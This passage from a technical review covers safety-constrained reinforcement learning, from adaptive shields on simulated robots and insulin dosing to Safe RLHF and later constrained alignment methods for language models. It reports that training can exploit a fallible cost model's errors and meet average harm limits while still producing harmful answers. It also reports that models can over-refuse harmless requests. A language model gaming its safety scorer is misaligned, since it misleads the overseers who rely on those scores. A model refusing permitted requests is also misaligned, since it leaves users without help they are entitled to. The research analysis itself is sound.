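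Even so, the shield helped most policies for type 1 patients. Perhaps the forecasts rank doses correctly even when the predicted levels are wrong. The rule against large doses may also account for much of the improvement, but the main comparisons don't separate its effect from that of the forecasts. These comparisons also average over age groups, so they don't show how much children benefited.

### A margin that grows with the error

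A shield can instead widen its margin when its predictions get worse. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Point and Car robots in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. They varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between episodes and hid the values from the agent. They scaled these parameters by factors of 0.3 to 1.7 in training and by either 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the tests, which also had more obstacles.

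The shield also fits a weighted sum of learned functions to recent data, and the policy receives the weights as an extra input. Near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions, predicts where each one leads, and accepts only those that keep a large enough distance from the obstacle. Conformal prediction sets the safety margin by using the size of past prediction errors to bound the next one. With 99 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 2 per cent, the basic method takes the 98th smallest error as its bound. The shield uses a version that adapts as conditions change.

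If the error bound fails at most 2 per cent of the time and a safe action is always available, the theorem limits unsafe steps to 2 per cent in the long run, or 20 in 1,000, which is close to the usual limit of 25. If no safe action is available 5 per cent of the time, the theorem's limit rises to 6.9 per cent. The program also needs the first 100 steps of every episode to collect errors, so it has no calibrated margin during those steps, when the robot's new behaviour is least familiar.

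In tests with unseen physics, the full method balanced reward and safety well on all four tasks, across three seeds and 100 episodes per policy. CPO and Sauté also kept safety costs low but earned less reward. The other methods received the true physical values as inputs, but that was not enough to make them safe.

The shield's own contribution is less clear, because the full method also adds a term to the training objective to discourage unsafe actions. During training on Point's Circle task, PPO-Lagrangian was unsafe in 13.4 per cent of steps. The extra term alone cut this to 2.2 per cent. With the shield added, the figure was between 2.0 and 4.3 per cent, depending on how many actions the shield sampled. On Car's Goal task, the full method was no safer than plain PPO-Lagrangian. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if the shield's training data covers extreme conditions poorly.

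### When the world keeps changing

A policy that keeps learning can adapt to new conditions, but it may forget how to stay safe. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) removed and restored the legs of simulated robots every million steps. They also had a robot arm switch between closing a faucet, pushing a button and closing a drawer, all without tipping over a coffee mug in its way. They compared eight algorithms with five seeds each.

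CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It jumped again when the button task returned, so CPO had not retained the safe behaviour it learned the first time.

Coursey and colleagues tried to prevent this with Safe EWC, which subtracts five times the cost from PPO's reward and penalises changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. On the damaged HalfCheetah, it had the lowest total cost per task, at 393, compared with 496 for CPO and 831 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the arm, its cost was 64 per cent lower than CPO's, but it completed 14 per cent of tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug on its side subtracts 450 from the reward at every step. With a penalty that large, the arm may have learned to avoid the mug rather than complete the task.

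Safe EWC reacts after a change and needs a signal that one has happened. A shield can also be designed to act in advance. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) forecasts how much traffic conditions will change and compares this with changes the agent has previously recovered from. If the forecast change is larger, the shield becomes stricter.

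In a simulated highway merge with ten seeds, the violation rate in the 1,000 steps after a change was 6.9 per cent without protection, 5.1 per cent with the shield, and 4.4 per cent with the shield and an added training penalty. But conditions changed on about half of all steps, so each period contained hundreds of further changes, and the results are weak evidence about recovery from any single change. Tomashevskiy doesn't fully analyse driving performance, so some of the improvement could come from the car merging less effectively.

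### From virtual patients to real ones

All four studies took place in simulation. One clear failure there is enough to show that a policy can meet its safety targets under one set of conditions and miss them under another. Simulated results are much weaker evidence that a shield would protect real people.

The diabetes simulator builds on one that US regulators accept for some preclinical testing, but Kwon and colleagues changed it, for example by doubling how fast type 1 patients absorb carbohydrates to make their blood sugar harder to control. The virtual patients also share the same equations and differ only in their parameter values, while a real patient may respond in ways the equations leave out.

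Both the policy and the forecaster also receive the time and size of the next meal. Real patients eat unplanned snacks, and Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts invalid. They call for tests on real clinical data and preplanned trials before anyone uses the shield in practice.

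## A harmlessness constraint in language model training

In the diabetes study, a formula turned each glucose reading into a cost. No formula can do this for a chatbot's answers, so a second neural network has to score their harmfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained such a network and used it to limit the harm in a language model's answers. *BeaverTails* (2023) notes that this method is a version of PPO-Lagrangian.

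### Two rankings and a safety label

Safe RLHF extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The reward model scores an answer only once it is complete.

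A single preference between two answers mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless. Dai and colleagues therefore had raters judge the two qualities separately. Raters first labelled each answer safe or harmful, with "safe" meaning no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. They then compared pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on harmlessness, compared with 62 per cent on a single overall preference.

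The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. It models the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ converts any number into a probability. If A scores 2 points higher than B, this probability is 88 per cent.

The cost model C learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the labels. For a pair in which w is the more harmful answer and l the less harmful one, it minimises

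−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w C(w)) − log σ(s_l C(l))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term puts the answers in the right order. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it.

### One update of the multiplier

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average instead:

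maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

They trained in three rounds, with d = 0 in the first and d = −3 in the other two. The second round started with λ = 0.5 and a multiplier learning rate α of 0.04. One update in that round might go like this:

1. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the two networks score the answers. Suppose the moving average of the cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit.
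2. PPO updates the language model using the same mixture of reward and cost advantages as in Safety Gym, here with λ = 0.5.
3. The program adds αλ(E[C] − d) to the logarithm of λ. Here that is 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04, which raises λ to 0.52.

A further penalty, based on KL divergence, keeps the model close to the version that started the round.

Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes λ change more slowly when it is small. The same excess of 2 would raise a λ of 2 by 0.35 and a λ of 0.1 by only 0.0008. If λ had fallen that low while the answers were safe, it would rise very slowly when harmful answers appeared.

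### From 53 per cent harmful answers to 2

Training started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Human raters judged its answers harmful on 53.08 per cent of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, this fell to 2.45 per cent. The raters also found the final model more helpful. Based on their comparisons, its Elo rating for helpfulness was 364 points above Alpaca's, equivalent to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons between the two.

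The multiplier alone can't explain the improvement, because before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to its training data.

A more direct test of the multiplier used GPT-4 as a judge to compare Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalty weights. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the same for harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. This supports an adjustable weight, although the tested values were far apart and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied across seeds.

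### Little direct evidence of oscillation

Dai and colleagues plot λ and the average cost for the first round only. They use it to illustrate that λ falls once the model meets the limit, which avoids excessive caution. They don't compare learning rates for λ, so the experiments don't show how easily it could start to oscillate.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of instability, from an experiment designed to provoke it. Li, Ju and Shroff trained the same Alpaca model with Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models, but used a multiplier learning rate of 0.5 and a policy learning rate about five times the original. At these settings, the standard method ended with worse safety, while their own method met the limit with competitive reward. The experiment shows that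 large steps can destabilise language model training, but not that this happens at ordinary settings.

The method replaces the latest excess g_t in the λ update with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which extrapolates the recent trend. If the excess falls from 3 to 2, the update uses 1. Over a whole run, these values add up to the ordinary sum plus one extra copy of the latest excess, so the change amounts to adding a small proportional term, as in PID control.

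The KL penalty also removes one problem from the monitoring task, where several policies tied at the right λ. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model π_ref, each λ has exactly one best policy:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β)

This holds if the policy can be any distribution over answers. A neural network can only approximate such a policy, so Li and colleagues prove that their last policy is close to the best one, with an error that depends on the approximation.

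### A low score from a fallible judge

Safe RLHF's cost model only predicts what raters would say about an answer, whereas Safety Gym's simulator can check directly whether a robot is inside a hazard. The cost model classified 95.6 per cent of test answers correctly in the first round, but only 84.5 and 85.9 per cent in the next two. Because the constraint only requires a low enough average score, a language model can meet it and still give harmful answers. Training can also exploit the cost model's errors, because it favours any answer with a low score, even if the score is wrong.

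The fall to 2.45 per cent is stronger evidence than a low cost score because people labelled the final answers. But the labels still depend on the 14 categories and on the prompts the researchers chose.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found safe answers that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe. One told a novelist that picking a lock without a lockpick isn't realistic and suggested a locksmith. Another refused to help someone steal government data and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts to keywords rather than meaning.

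They also blame the rankings, though this criticism is less convincing than the one about keyword errors. Five answers to a prompt make ten pairs but have only five labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero. This doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which counts both answers' labels again in every pair. If the highest-scoring safe answer scored above zero, the label term in each of its pairs would push its score down harder than the ranking term could push it up.

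CS-RLHF instead trains a classifier, based on Llama-2-7B-chat, only on safe and unsafe labels. It also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, λ · max(0, E[C] − d). The classifier agreed with human safety judgements about 92 per cent of the time, and human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF's answers in about 60 per cent of comparisons.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the violation is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires λ to be at least 1,000, but in practice they use a moderate value. The theorem also covers only the classifier's average score, so it gives no guarantee about harmful answers that the classifier misses.

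Dai and colleagues had tried a safety classifier as the cost model in 2023 and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined model. The studies used different data and training objectives, so they don't show which kind of cost model is better.

### Overcounting refusals

A model can meet a harm limit by refusing too much, so *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) added a second limit, on refusals. The model should help with at most 10 per cent of harmful requests and refuse at most 10 per cent of harmless ones. Each limit has its own λ. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that reads images and text, and used another open model with 4 billion parameters to score the answers.

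The scorer ranked answers well but greatly overestimated refusals. Its average refusal probability on harmless requests was 18 per cent, when the real rate was 2 per cent. If a scorer overestimates a rate by b, the multiplier λ can settle only where the real rate equals the limit minus b. With a limit of 10 per cent and b of 16 percentage points, the real rate would have to be −6 per cent, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and discouraged refusals that the harm limit was supposed to encourage.

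Han's remedy uses a few hundred labelled answers to convert the scores into realistic rates without changing their order. The constraints and penalties use the converted scores, while the basic reward keeps the original ones. To test the explanation, Han distorted the scores of a better-calibrated model, Jev, again without changing their order. Cubing a probability of 0.3 gives 0.027, for example, while raising 0.05 to the power 0.3 gives 0.41. The table shows what happened to the harm multiplier and the share of harmful answers, averaged over three seeds:

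| Scores used for the limits | Harm multiplier | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | none | 11.0% |
| Too low (cubed) | falls to 0 | 12.2% |
| Unchanged | settles | 7.5% |
| Converted to realistic rates | settles | 5.8% |
| Too high (power 0.3) | rises to its cap of 10 | 7.1% |

A biased score can therefore make λ fail without oscillating, by switching it off or driving it to its maximum. The averages also hide differences between runs. With unchanged scores, the limits cut harm by 4.6 and 5.7 percentage points in two seeds but by only 0.2 in the third.

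Han found a second failure in the learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO has no value network, so it samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. On a harmful request, the reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the harm score. Raising λ scales all the differences within the group equally, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that scaling. In three runs, λ climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2 per cent of answers were harmful, compared with 8.9 per cent without any limits. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses the same step. Standardising reward and cost separately before applying λ avoids the problem.

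With both corrections, harmful answers on about 1,000 adversarial prompts fell from 8.9 to 4.8 per cent. Refusals on 100 harmless requests rose from 1.3 to 4 per cent. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful answers to 5 per cent, but the model then refused 25 per cent of the harmless requests.

These results depend on another judge, a larger language model that labelled both the test answers and the answers used for the conversion. Labels from a different model gave similar results. A human annotator also checked 200 answers and found that the judge had identified only 72 per cent of the harmful ones. For one pair of runs, the harm rate estimated from the human labels also fell, from 13.6 per cent before conversion to 8.2 per cent after it. The judge's figures were 12.7 and 7.1 per cent, so it understated how much harm remained.

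### Averages that leave harmful answers

A limit on average cost can be met even when some answers are harmful, just as it was met despite unsafe robot episodes. This is easier in Safe RLHF because a very safe answer has a negative cost that offsets a harmful one, whereas a robot's cost can't fall below zero. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +15 average −3, which meets the limit in Safe RLHF's later rounds.

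HC-RLHF, a 2025 method, requires high confidence that the average meets the limit. This guards against sampling error, but the limit still applies to an average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead balances reward against cost as the model generates each answer.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs with a method called RAD. It sorts the costs of the trained model and of the starting model from lowest to highest, compares them position by position, and requires

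∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_start(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost at position q, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and w sets how much each position counts. The formula counts only improvements, so with equal weights and κ = 10, a model could meet it by lowering the cost of 90 per cent of answers by 12 points while the worst 10 per cent got worse. Putting more weight on the highest costs makes this harder.

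The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with three training seeds per version. The share of safe answers was calculated from the judgments of the cost model used in training. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared the answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, and judged some of the comparisons to be ties.

| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
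|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, near one chosen position | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, highest costs only | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, weight rising exponentially | 96% | 28% | 20% |

Weighting the highest costs improved results on both measures, although the version that used only those costs was less helpful than Safe RLHF. The version that focused on one position was the least safe according to the cost model, but it won more HarmBench comparisons than it lost. Its results varied widely between seeds, so this may be due to chance.

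Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how many safe answers a model may unlearn when it trains on new examples. They use supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate given answers, rather than reinforcement learning. For each of 5,000 safe answers, they measure Δ, the fall in the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. At most 5 per cent may have a Δ above 0.1, a drop of about 10 per cent in probability.

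Training can't use a count like this directly because it jumps whenever an answer crosses the threshold. They replace it with a smooth, stricter condition, which at their settings simplifies to

average of max(0, Δ) ≤ 0.005

This is still an average, but answers that become more probable can no longer offset those that become less probable. If a training step would break the condition, the program makes the smallest correction needed to meet it, much as action projection corrects a robot's action.

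Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 3.5 models, using training data in which half the examples were harmful. They report that it consistently outperformed existing defences. The guarantee requires exact gradients, but in real training gradients are estimated from small batches. The guarantee also covers only the probabilities of the 5,000 listed answers, so the model could meet the limit and still write something harmful in response to a new prompt.
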